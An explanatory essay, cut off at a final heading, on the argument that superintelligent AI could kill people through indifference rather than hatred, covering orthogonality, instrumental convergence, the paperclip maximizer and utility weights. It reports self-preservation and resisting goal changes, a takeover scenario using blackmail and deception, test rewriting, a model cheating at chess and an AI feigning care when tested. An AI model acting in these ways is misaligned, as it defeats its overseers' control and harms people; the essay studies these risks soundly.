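# The argument that advanced AI is dangerous through indifference rather than hatred

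## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

One of the oldest arguments in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do harm and how to prevent it, is that a very powerful AI could kill everyone without bearing people any ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known wording in a chapter drafted in 2006 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The AI, he wrote, "neither hates you, nor loves you", and he added that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". On this view, great power and a goal that takes no account of people would be enough to make an AI this dangerous.

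Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea, familiar from films, that machines turn on their makers out of resentment or contempt. His example is Agent Smith in *The Matrix* (1999), a program that seems unemotional until, while interrogating a human prisoner, he vents his disgust with humanity and his face shows the universal human expression of disgust. Yudkowsky calls this anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. Disgust and anger depend on complicated machinery that evolution built into our species, and an artificial mind with a different history need not have it. The habit is hard to break. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which Barrett and Keil gave people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. The readers' answers and retellings still showed strong anthropomorphism, though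 less than those of people who had read the same stories about God.

His reasoning tells equally against the film robot that grows fond of its makers. If hatred needs special machinery, so does affection.

### Two claims in one sentence

Yudkowsky's sentence combines two claims that need separate arguments. Half A is that if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) were indifferent to people, people would die. Half B is that a superintelligence built by present methods would be indifferent to them. Being indifferent here means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to people.

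The split already appears in Yudkowsky's chapter. Just before the famous line about atoms, he imagines an AI that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and he calls this fatal *if* the AI does not choose among the arrangements by how they affect living things and people. This conditional is half A. The line about atoms gives no reason to think the condition would hold.

Writers from the same circle have since argued for the two halves separately. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) lists as separate key points that artificial superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, takes half B as given and argues that an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy it. *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book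 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on a point from each half: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem (half A), and AI is unlikely to care about people even a little (half B).

Whether an indifferent superintelligence would be fatal is a separate question from whether a superintelligence would be indifferent. Someone may accept that indifference would be fatal and yet expect an AI trained on human writing to pick up some concern for people. Someone else may expect complete indifference and think people would survive it, perhaps because the AI could get all the resources it needs from space or would gain something by trading with them.

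Two readers can agree on the overall risk while disagreeing sharply about the steps that lead to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader puts the chance that a superintelligence would be indifferent at 30%, and the chance that people would die if it were at 90%. A second reader puts them at 90% and 30%. If someone builds a superintelligence, both readers put the chance of death by this route at 27%. Even if half B is false, people would not necessarily be safe, since an AI that was not indifferent might be hostile, or might care about people in a way they would hate.

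### Superintelligence, goals and misalignment

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford who later co-edited the 2008 volume, defined superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect far better than the ablest people "in practically every field", including scientific invention, wisdom and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do what no single scientist can, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and cannot, for instance, hold a conversation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

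The claim that indifference is enough to make an AI dangerous depends on the AI being highly capable. Deep Blue gave no weight to anyone's welfare, but it hurt nobody because all it could do was choose chess moves.

The argument also relies on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has an inner drive to do it, but people with very different ambitions all do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of those ambitions.

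A natural objection is that an AI might not have goals at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main argument when he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. He now counts his arguments from that time among those that come to mind first and have well-known rejoinders. One rejoinder is that "goal" can be meant in a weak sense. Bostrom allows for a system with no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires, so long as it searches effectively for ways to bring about some outcome. A chess program doesn't long to win, but its opponent should still expect it to make winning moves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, add that developers have strong incentives to build AI that pursues goals on its own, whatever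 one thinks of existing systems.

An AI is misaligned when its aims differ from those its makers intended. A small example would be a coding assistant that rewrites the tests because it aims to pass them, when its developers want working software. A misaligned AI isn't always indifferent to people. One that valued human safety above everything else, and locked people indoors to prevent accidents, would be badly misaligned even though it cared about people a great deal.

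### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example of the argument comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper, in which he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change this goal and turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The example combines two ideas that Bostrom later set out as separate theses.

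The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind could be more capable than every living engineer and negotiator and use its abilities only to make paperclips. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis could be true even if a fully rational being would see that paperclips are pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains due on a future Tuesday. This indifference may well be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom admits some limits to the thesis, since a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for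 long.

The thesis concerns which minds are possible. It does not address how likely developers are to build each kind, and much of the dispute is about that likelihood. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the paperclip story as highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. If the two develop together in real systems, half B becomes less likely, even if a brilliant paperclip maker remains possible in principle. By contrast, MIRI's researchers argue in *The problem* (2025), the version of their essay on the forum LessWrong, that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so not knowing the specifics is no reason to think a good outcome as likely as a bad one. The strength of this argument depends on whether the way developers make AI favours the goals people would like.

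Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. The paperclip maximizer has a use for each. It makes no more paperclips if someone switches it off, and its future self will make fewer if someone rewrites its goal. Better reasoning, better machines, more metal and more energy all raise its output. An AI that calculates decimals of pi, another of Bostrom's examples, would need computers instead of factories, but the means it would seek are nearly the same.

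To such a machine, Bostrom writes in a footnote, people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". They also use land and energy that the machine could use. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches the same result from economics, concluding that a superintelligence would simply take the resources it wanted from people. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish it in the strong form that the case for danger requires.

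Yudkowsky himself connects the line about atoms to instrumental convergence. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted a list of statements from Yudkowsky, who had asked him which ones he denied. The first is orthogonality. The second is instrumental convergence, illustrated by a paperclip maximizer that does not hate anyone, but for which leaving people alive means forgoing the paperclips that their atoms could have become. Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", which concedes a point about orthogonality but does not affect half A. Orthogonality gives half B modest support by removing the comforting thought that great intelligence would bring kindness.

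According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later explained that he meant the paperclip story to describe an AI that people give some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. Readers often take the story to be about a careless order, in which somebody tells a machine to make paperclips and it obeys too well. Bostrom's 2003 text is closer to that reading, since he has well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system. Yudkowsky's version is the relevant one for half B, because nobody writes a final goal into a present-day model.

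### How developers train present models

Developers make the models behind products such as ChatGPT in two broad stages. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. In the second stage, the model produces answers and carries out tasks, and the results are scored by people who compare answers, by another model that imitates such people's ratings, or by an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, a process called reinforcement learning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the reward changes the network's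 numbers but does not thereby become the network's goal. A high score therefore shows that the behaviour satisfied the scorer, but not what, if anything, the model has come to aim at. The podcast Clearer Thinking, in an episode with Soares, describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted".

People on both sides of half B can appeal to this recipe. A network trained to continue human writing has learned a great deal about human concern for others and may have taken on some of that concern. It may equally have learned to predict what a caring person would write, which is different from caring, and then learned in the second stage to do whatever scores well.

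### Misuse and consciousness

The argument is about AI that kills people when nobody wanted it to. A tyrant or terrorist with an obedient AI is a different danger, because the ill will is human. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that successful alignment could make this second danger worse, because an operator can only carry out a plan through an AI that reliably does what the operator wants. Rendall and colleagues similarly distinguish the familiar risks in international politics of an arms race, war and defeat by a rival from the new risk of losing control of the AI.

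The argument also leaves open whether AI is conscious. Indifference here concerns what affects an agent's choices, whether or not the agent feels anything. Yudkowsky's chapter uses natural selection as the example of a process that produces complex working machinery without a mind. A system without an inner life could likewise plan a factory on the site of a city. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a commenter speaking for MIRI called consciousness "a conceptually separate issue from intelligence", but added that people at MIRI had thought about it quite a bit and did not want others to ignore it.

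## Where the sentence came from and how it spread

Yudkowsky's line about atoms comes at the end of a speculative story about nanotechnology in section 9 of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume. He had drafted the chapter by 31 August 2006. He begins the section by warning readers about such stories, because each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true but tends to make people find it more believable.

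He goes on anyway, partly because he thinks the usual picture of a clever AI is too tame. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between such an AI and people would be more like the gap between species. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works, or what people had to do to make one. People usually imagine something closer to a human genius, who would patent inventions, publish brilliant papers or lead a political faction. This makes for good drama because the heroes can fear such a villain and still defeat it.

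### A week to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with how fast a mind could run. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 150 metres per second, and each operation at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for a computation at room temperature. He concludes that a mind could run a million times faster than a human brain without exotic hardware, completing a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

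Human hands and ordinary machines would seem very slow to a mind that fast. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine all of humanity locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through a slow alien tentacle or a robot arm that moves a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. People would then look for the quickest way to build better tools. He suggests molecular nanotechnology as the AI's way to do this. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* associates this idea with Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which tiny mobile "assemblers" bond atoms into stable patterns and can build almost anything the laws of nature allow.

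In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI develops nanotechnology by first working out how proteins fold, well enough to design DNA that codes for proteins with specific jobs. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then gets someone to mix the vials that arrive, through payment, blackmail or deception. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. The AI uses this machine to build better ones until it has full nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guesses that this could take about a week, or 19,500 years of the AI's thinking time. He admits that this is only a scenario he happened to think of, and that he might find a better one if he had that long to think.

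A commenter in the forum discussion *For FAI*, who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living, doubted that a lack of intelligence is all that stops people from making an assembler out of a few bottles from a chemical supplier. Moving individual atoms means overcoming very large binding energies, and the equations that describe them become much harder to solve as the number of particles grows. The commenter compared the task to building whatever you like out of Lego by shaking the bin while blindfolded, and was unsure whether even a superhuman intelligence could do it.

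Protein folding has proved easier than it looked in 2006. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) lists a promising breakthrough on it among the successes of deep learning. But folding is only the start of Yudkowsky's route, and the commenter doubts the steps after it. Yudkowsky and Soares still discuss the technology in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They concede that it is hard to say what a superintelligence would invent, just as a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions, but they add that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or even centuries ahead.

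The argument does not depend on the one-week schedule. Yudkowsky allows for other kinds of fast infrastructure, and he describes absolute power as a conservative assumption for engineers to make. A bridge that can carry lorries can also carry cars, and he thinks people should likewise build only an AI that would not hurt them even if it had magical powers. A reader who finds nanotechnology far-fetched can still accept this as a rule for designers.

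The word "atoms" is harder to justify without nanotechnology, because an AI limited to ordinary industry would have little use for the atoms in a human body. It would be more likely to endanger people by taking their land or energy, or by stopping them from interfering.

### What the line loses on its own

Yudkowsky first states his condition, that an AI able to rearrange the solar system takes no account of people. He then writes, in the draft's wording, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and adds the clause about atoms. In the next sentence he turns to speed, writing that by the time you have finished thinking that you should do something, you have already lost.

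When people quote the line alone, they drop the condition, so a conditional claim sounds like a prediction and "the AI" sounds like AI in general. In the passage, "the AI" is one that Yudkowsky calls unFriendly, meaning roughly that its makers have failed to give it motives that are good for people. In the next paragraph, he describes a Friendly AI with the same technology, which could eliminate disease.

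Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of prediction earlier in the chapter. He imagines someone reasoning that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to infer what an AI will do from what it could do, without asking about its motives. Another of his examples, much closer to the slogan, is the reasoning that people should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. He objects that this needs a separate argument that the AI would decide to do it. Half B would have to be part of that argument.

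The philosopher Colin Allen treated this caution as the main message of a 2012 book chapter in which Yudkowsky reused some of the same material. Allen read it as advice to be neither terrified of superhuman AI nor naive about how hard it would be to make it nice. He also complained that Yudkowsky jumped to superhuman intelligence without explaining how anyone would get there. Allen thought the route mattered because the risks might be rather different if superhuman AI grew out of self-driving cars than if it grew out of military robots.

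Yudkowsky uses the same form in a less famous sentence of the 2008 chapter, where he writes that evolution is not friendly, "nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". Before the 1960s, many biologists expected evolution to produce benign outcomes and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. They were wrong because natural selection does not work backward from outcomes people would like. In his conclusion, Yudkowsky describes nature as a whole as indifferent rather than cruel, though he finds the two often hard to tell apart. For example, a tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis had no hope of inventing a cure, but the disease still killed him.

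These comparisons make it easy to believe that something can kill on a vast scale without wanting to. They are weaker evidence that an AI would be equally uncaring, since developers train AI to be helpful and natural selection had no such training.

### Earlier and parallel statements

Stories about creations that turn on their makers go back at least to *Frankenstein*, as Burden and colleagues note in their history of the field. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good made the worry more precise. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People could lose control of such a machine even if it resented no one.

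Burden and colleagues write that in the 2000s, researchers on AI risk began to model an AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Indifference follows naturally from this model, because you have to specify what the agent values, and anything you leave out, even by accident, counts for nothing. Burden and colleagues caution that people do not obviously behave like this, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

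The clearest forerunner of Yudkowsky's line is Bostrom's 2003 paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns the planet into factories. Yudkowsky had also been writing for some years about the other part of the argument, the AI's overwhelming power. In early work for MIRI, which he founded in 2000 under another name, he expected the first self-improving AI to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". His 2006 line was new mostly in its wording, which describes the fate of "you" rather than of the planet.

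In 2008, the year the chapter came out, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*. It was an early statement of what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence, and gave a general reason why an AI might try to acquire the atoms. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, points out that the argument rests on several assumptions and applies to a restricted class of AI, such as systems that improve themselves and maximise utility, under particular circumstances, such as free-market competition.

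Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, built on Omohundro's work in a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would develop "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status". They considered it a more plausible danger that AIs may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. This version doesn't mention atoms or nanotechnology. The AIs have robots and access to data networks, and they could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If they had uses for it that served their goals better than supporting human life, human survival "would become unlikely". This version is less memorable than the line about atoms, but it states the condition on which the danger depends and assumes much less about future technology.

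### Ants, pigs and gorillas

The physicist Stephen Hawking brought a similar idea to a much larger audience in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit. He wrote that the real risk from AI was competence rather than malice. He compared such an AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who does not hate ants but will flood an anthill that is in the way.

A year later Eden told policymakers that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, *not* malevolence", and reported that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprising seen in films. He too uses the example of an anthill, in his case one in the way of a motorway. He adds pigs, which farmers keep in cramped cages because people like bacon, and sea minks, which hunters unintentionally drove to extinction. The ants die because they are in the way, but people want the pigs and minks for their bodies, and Yudkowsky's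 line puts humans in the same position as the pigs.

Eden also uses "indifference" quite differently, to describe a well-meaning AI that fails to understand what people value and decides that they would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs. Such an AI would give people's welfare a great deal of weight but be wrong about what it consists of.

The ant analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. In the comments under Caplan's 2016 post, a reader quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said that people do not exterminate ants, except for the few that invade their homes, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. Another reader replied that ants do useful ecological work, while a superintelligence might not need people for anything. The analogy does not settle the disagreement, because it leaves open how much of the Earth the AI would want and what it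 would lose by leaving people alone.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws a comparison with gorillas instead. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he observes that the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide, because humans became more intelligent. Many people are fond of gorillas, yet gorillas are still endangered. The comparison is therefore mainly about power, and it could apply even to an AI that cared somewhat about people.

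### From a passage to a slogan

Yudkowsky has reworded the line several times. The draft has "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and the book has "neither hates you, nor loves you". In the version he put to Caplan in 2016, he left out love and changed the use of the atoms from "something else" to making paperclips. People who repeat the line often shorten "made out of atoms" to "made of atoms".

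Caplan agreed with that statement but rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion. He did not expect AI to become vastly more capable in a short time. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because governments would build them that way on purpose. One reader objected that if an AI can be dangerous without hating anyone, people could easily make a dangerous one by accident. The objection is reasonable, although how easily this could happen depends on which goals developers are likely to produce by mistake.

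On his page for the chapter, Yudkowsky allows anyone to copy and distribute the draft as long as they credit him and do not alter it. MIRI hosts a complete Korean translation. The science writer Tom Chivers used the draft's wording for the title of *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), his book about Yudkowsky and the community around him, though the title alone could be read as reassuring.

Some later writers apply the formula to current chatbots. Ramirez, a blogger at the Times of Israel, writes that one AI system "does not hate humans" but "does not love us either", and offers the system's own responses as evidence. This evidence is weak. Such systems learn from human writing, which includes a good deal about cold, calculating machines, so a system could give these answers whatever its actual aims were.

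In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Yudkowsky said that something very powerful and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect". This version is broader than the one from 2006 because it does not depend on the AI having a use for anyone's atoms. An AI might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival, or it might make the Earth too hot to live on while pursuing some other goal.

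## What indifference means and how it differs from hatred

The argument about AI needs a narrower meaning of "indifferent" than everyday speech, in which an indifferent person may be bored, distracted, cold or faintly hostile. Suppose that an agent's choices fit a ranking of possible outcomes, and let U be the function that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent would choose over others. The agent is indifferent to people if changing only what happens to them never changes the value of U. For example, if two outcomes differ only in that people live in one and die in the other, U is the same for both.

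In the hostile case, U rises when people are harmed, all else being equal. In the slightly caring case, U rises a little when people live.

The condition that nothing else changes is important. A paperclip maximizer with human workers would prefer them alive for as long as they made paperclips, but it is still indifferent to them, because their deaths would make no difference to U if the number of paperclips stayed the same. *Existential Indifference* (2026) uses a definition of the same form to describe an AI that is indifferent to its own existence. Such an AI may still keep itself running when it is the best available tool for its goal. Similarly, an AI that is indifferent to people may look after them while they are useful, but would have no reason to continue afterwards.

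### Three plans

Economists use a similar scheme to describe how people treat one another. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) gives a formula that John Ledyard proposed in 1994, in which a person's utility is their own payoff plus α times the total payoff of everyone else. A person is altruistic if α is positive, spiteful if it is negative, and concerned only with their own payoff if it is zero.

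For an AI, the formula becomes U = G + wP, where G is how well a plan serves the AI's goal, P is what happens to people, and w is the weight the AI gives P. Let P be 1 if people live, 0 if they die, and −1 if the AI torments them before they die. Suppose the AI wants as much computing capacity as possible and has three plans, with invented scores.

| Plan | G | U if indifferent (w = 0) | U if slightly caring (w = 2) | U if hostile (w = −10) |
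|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build over all farmland, and people starve | 101 | **101** | 101 | 101 |
| B: build around the farmland, and people live | 100 | 100 | **102** | 90 |
| C: divert machines to tormenting people, who then die | 95 | 95 | 93 | **105** |

The indifferent AI chooses plan A and kills everyone for a gain of one unit of computing capacity. Any weight above 1 would make it choose plan B. The hostile AI chooses plan C, giving up six units to make people suffer.

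Every weight between −6 and 1 leads to plan A. An AI that mildly disliked people (w = −3) or cared about them too little (w = 0.5) would kill them in exactly the same way as an indifferent one. The argument therefore holds even if the weight isn't exactly zero, as long as it is too small to change the choice. How small that is in reality depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare people.

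In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) built a weight of this kind into simple learning agents and called it a "caring coefficient". In one experiment, two agents move around a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, losing a point for each step. Each has to collect wood and a hammer, use a key to enter a factory, make a box and leave, but there is only one key. If the first agent gives the second zero weight, it leaves with the key and finishes on −24. The second agent can then no longer make its box and finishes on −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by one point and raise the second's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

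The agent keeps the key because that saves it a point. It doesn't count the other agent's 90 points, but it has nothing against that agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that someone could also set the coefficient so that an agent deliberately makes others worse off.

An agent can also give different people different weights. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) describes players who are partly altruistic towards one neighbour, spiteful towards another and neutral towards a third. An AI might likewise care about its operator and be indifferent to everyone else. Even concern for one person can make others worse off. In another example in *Be Considerate*, an agent with no concern for a garden's owner walks straight through it. If the agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it goes around the garden. If it gives the owner a weight of 10, it builds a fence, which forces a third agent to take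 the long way too.

People's choices depend on more than a single weight, and the same might be true of an AI's. Capraro and Perc describe experiments in which one player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the offer. People are more likely to accept two units out of ten when the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing than when it was an equal split. The payoffs are identical, so no weight on payoffs can explain the difference. Capraro and Perc conclude that people also follow personal norms about which actions are right. An AI could give people's survival no weight and still reject plan A because it followed a rule against killing. The rule would have to be robust, however, since the AI would gain a unit by finding a way around it.

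### Indifference by omission

Designers can make an agent indifferent to something without meaning to, just by leaving it out of the agent's objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could not list everything else the robot might damage. The robot would give no weight to anything they left out, so it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

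Leaving people out of an AI's objective removes a reason to protect them without creating a reason to harm them. An indifferent AI would have no preference between two plans with the same score. Russell (2014) makes a stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine*: when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this is not immediately obvious. Extreme values are likely if the AI is maximising something, but might not be if it only needs to keep something at an ordinary level.

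### Ignorance, carelessness and dislike

Descriptions of indifference often include ignorance. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) retells Stephen Hawking's anthill story with engineers who "don't care or even notice" the anthill. Hawking's own version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, doesn't depend on anyone failing to notice it.

The engineers' response to being told about the ants can distinguish indifference from ignorance and carelessness. Engineers who were only ignorant would change the plan if they could, as would careless engineers, who care about the ants but didn't check. Indifferent engineers would carry on, however careful they were about everything that affected the dam. Many real engineers would move the dam slightly if it cost nothing, so strictly speaking they care a little about ants. The ants die because the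 engineers give them too little weight.

An indifferent AI might understand people extremely well. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) borrows a definition of empathy as simulating another's psychological states while keeping a clear distinction between oneself and the other. An AI could do this very well and use the results only to predict people's behavior or manipulate them. To make their agents considerate, Kampik and colleagues have to add rules about when an agent should give way to others.

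Dislike corresponds to a negative weight. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. An AI that punished people only to deter them would not count. Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training might produce spite. For example, if developers repeatedly select whichever agent beats the others, hurting rivals directly helps an agent succeed, and it might come to value hurting them for its own sake. This is a hypothesis about training, and whether existing models show hostility is a separate question.

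The difference between indifference and spite affects what people could do about a dangerous AI. If people could make plan A two units worse for the AI, the indifferent AI in the table would switch to plan B, but the hostile one would still choose plan C. Spite also makes deals harder. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) studies bidders who, depending on their own payoffs, also try to reduce what their rivals get. It finds that if auction rules must be proof against this spite, reward honest bids, treat all bidders alike and be ones bidders would willingly accept, the auction can never sell the item. An indifferent agent would not object to an arrangement just because somebody else gained from it.

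It can be just as hard to tell care from indifference, because an indifferent AI will help people whenever helping serves its goal. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose making an AI give up more and more to help, and watching when it stops. They tested simple learning agents and found that those trained with a reward that included others' interests were less sensitive to how much they had to give up than more self-interested ones. The test would be less informative for an AI that recognised it, since the AI might keep helping in order to look caring.

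### Conflict of interest

People and an indifferent AI could still end up as opponents. Kampik and colleagues define a conflict of interests as a situation in which no combination of actions gives every agent its best result. Their example is two vehicles approaching a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. Each would get its best result by going first, so their interests conflict without any hostility between them.

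Indifference and conflict can each occur without the other. Two doctors who care about their patients may come into conflict because each wants the last dose of a drug for a different person. An AI whose only goal is to finish a calculation on a computer that nobody else needs is indifferent to people but not in conflict with them.

An AI that is indifferent to people but in conflict with them may behave much like an enemy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an AI could resist being switched off without hating anyone, and that its reason to keep running may disappear once the task is finished or another system can take over. Engineers trying to contain such an AI may still do well to plan as if it were hostile, because it would look for weaknesses in their defences either way.

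A chess program can oppose a player completely without any ill will. McShane, writing in the Spectator, explains that an engine searches a branching tree of possible positions, scores them and uses the scores to choose its move. It contests every pawn and calculates the opponent's best replies, but the opponent's feelings don't affect the scores. However, an article in the newsletter Human Progress observes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate.

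Unlike a chess engine, a general-purpose model playing chess may be able to take actions outside the game. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reports on a study in which researchers had AI models play against Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. Some of the models cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which turned to Stockfish itself for help. Both the engine's play and the models' cheating can be explained without hostility.

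### Evolution, viruses and polluters

Evolution and viruses fit the definition only loosely, because neither ranks outcomes or makes plans. A virus gives no weight to its host's life, but only because it gives no weight to anything. It can become milder without caring about its host, because a strain that leaves people well enough to walk around may spread further than one that confines them to bed.

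Biologists also use the word "spite" for behaviour that involves no feelings. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral* (2018) defines it as accepting harm to oneself in order to do greater harm to someone else. For example, a population of organisms may weaken itself somewhat by producing a toxin but benefit when the toxin kills its competitors. This is not hatred under the definition of hostility used for AI, because the harm is a means to an advantage. The paper suggests that resistance to action on climate change might be partly spiteful in the same sense, if a country expects its rivals to suffer most.

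A company that pollutes a river is usually indifferent to the people downstream, not hostile to them. Its managers may be kind, but if the company chooses its methods by profit alone, illness downstream has no effect on the choice. A large enough fine would make it clean up, because the fine reduces profit, but would not make it care. One way to test for hostility is to ask what the company would do if everyone downstream moved away. An indifferent company would keep polluting because that would still be the cheapest method, while one that had paid extra to pollute in order to hurt people would no longer have a reason to.

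### The hurricane objection

Almost everything in the universe, including hurricanes, is indifferent to people too, and most of it is harmless. It may therefore seem odd to call AI dangerous because it is indifferent.

The danger comes from indifference combined with power and planning. A hurricane has enormous power but cannot choose where it goes. It will not search for a gap in a town's sea wall or follow people who leave. An AI might do both if people were obstructing its plans. Planning also makes the indifference matter more. A hurricane that was fond of people would do the same damage, because it cannot steer. The AI in the table can choose between plans, so a weight of 2 on people's survival is enough to save them.

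This answers the objection, but it also means that indifference is only one part of the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki include capability, autonomy, access to outside systems and weak safeguards among the conditions they examine, and caution that such properties together do not guarantee a catastrophe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* likewise holds that misalignment and a vast advantage in strength are not enough to guarantee one. It considers increasingly bad situations for people. In the mildest, people can still punish the AI. In a worse one, they cannot, but AIs compete for what people produce. In the worst, a single AI has no rivals and no long-term stake in humanity's future.

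*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic. It argues that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into cooperation, avoidance or mutual indifference, which makes indifference one of the ways agents live in peace. But this claim is about agents that are powerful relative to one another, so it offers little reassurance if an AI becomes so strong that people can no longer harm or hinder it.

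The AI in the table is indifferent, powerful and able to plan, but it kills people only because plan A scores one unit more than plan B. That extra unit is an assumption of the example, and anyone arguing that the danger is real has to explain where it would come from.

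## Why an agent with no interest in people would want what they need

Half A, the claim that indifference in a superintelligence would be fatal, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI can overpower humanity.
2. Its aims give people no weight.
3. More resources always serve its aims better.
4. Keeping people alive uses up some of those resources or endangers the aims.
5. So the AI acts in ways that kill people.

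Half A assumes premises 1 and 2, and premise 4 depends mostly on physical facts, such as how much land and energy people need. Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 3, which is a claim about what the AI wants. The conclusion also requires that the AI does what serves its aims, and that it gains more from harming people than it loses by doing so.

The word "always" in premise 3 matters because an AI could need some resources, as almost any aim does, without being dangerous. If it needed only one warehouse of computers, it could do its work without hurting anybody. Its demand for resources would endanger everyone only if it still had a use for another warehouse after filling a million.

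### Chess robots and burning bits

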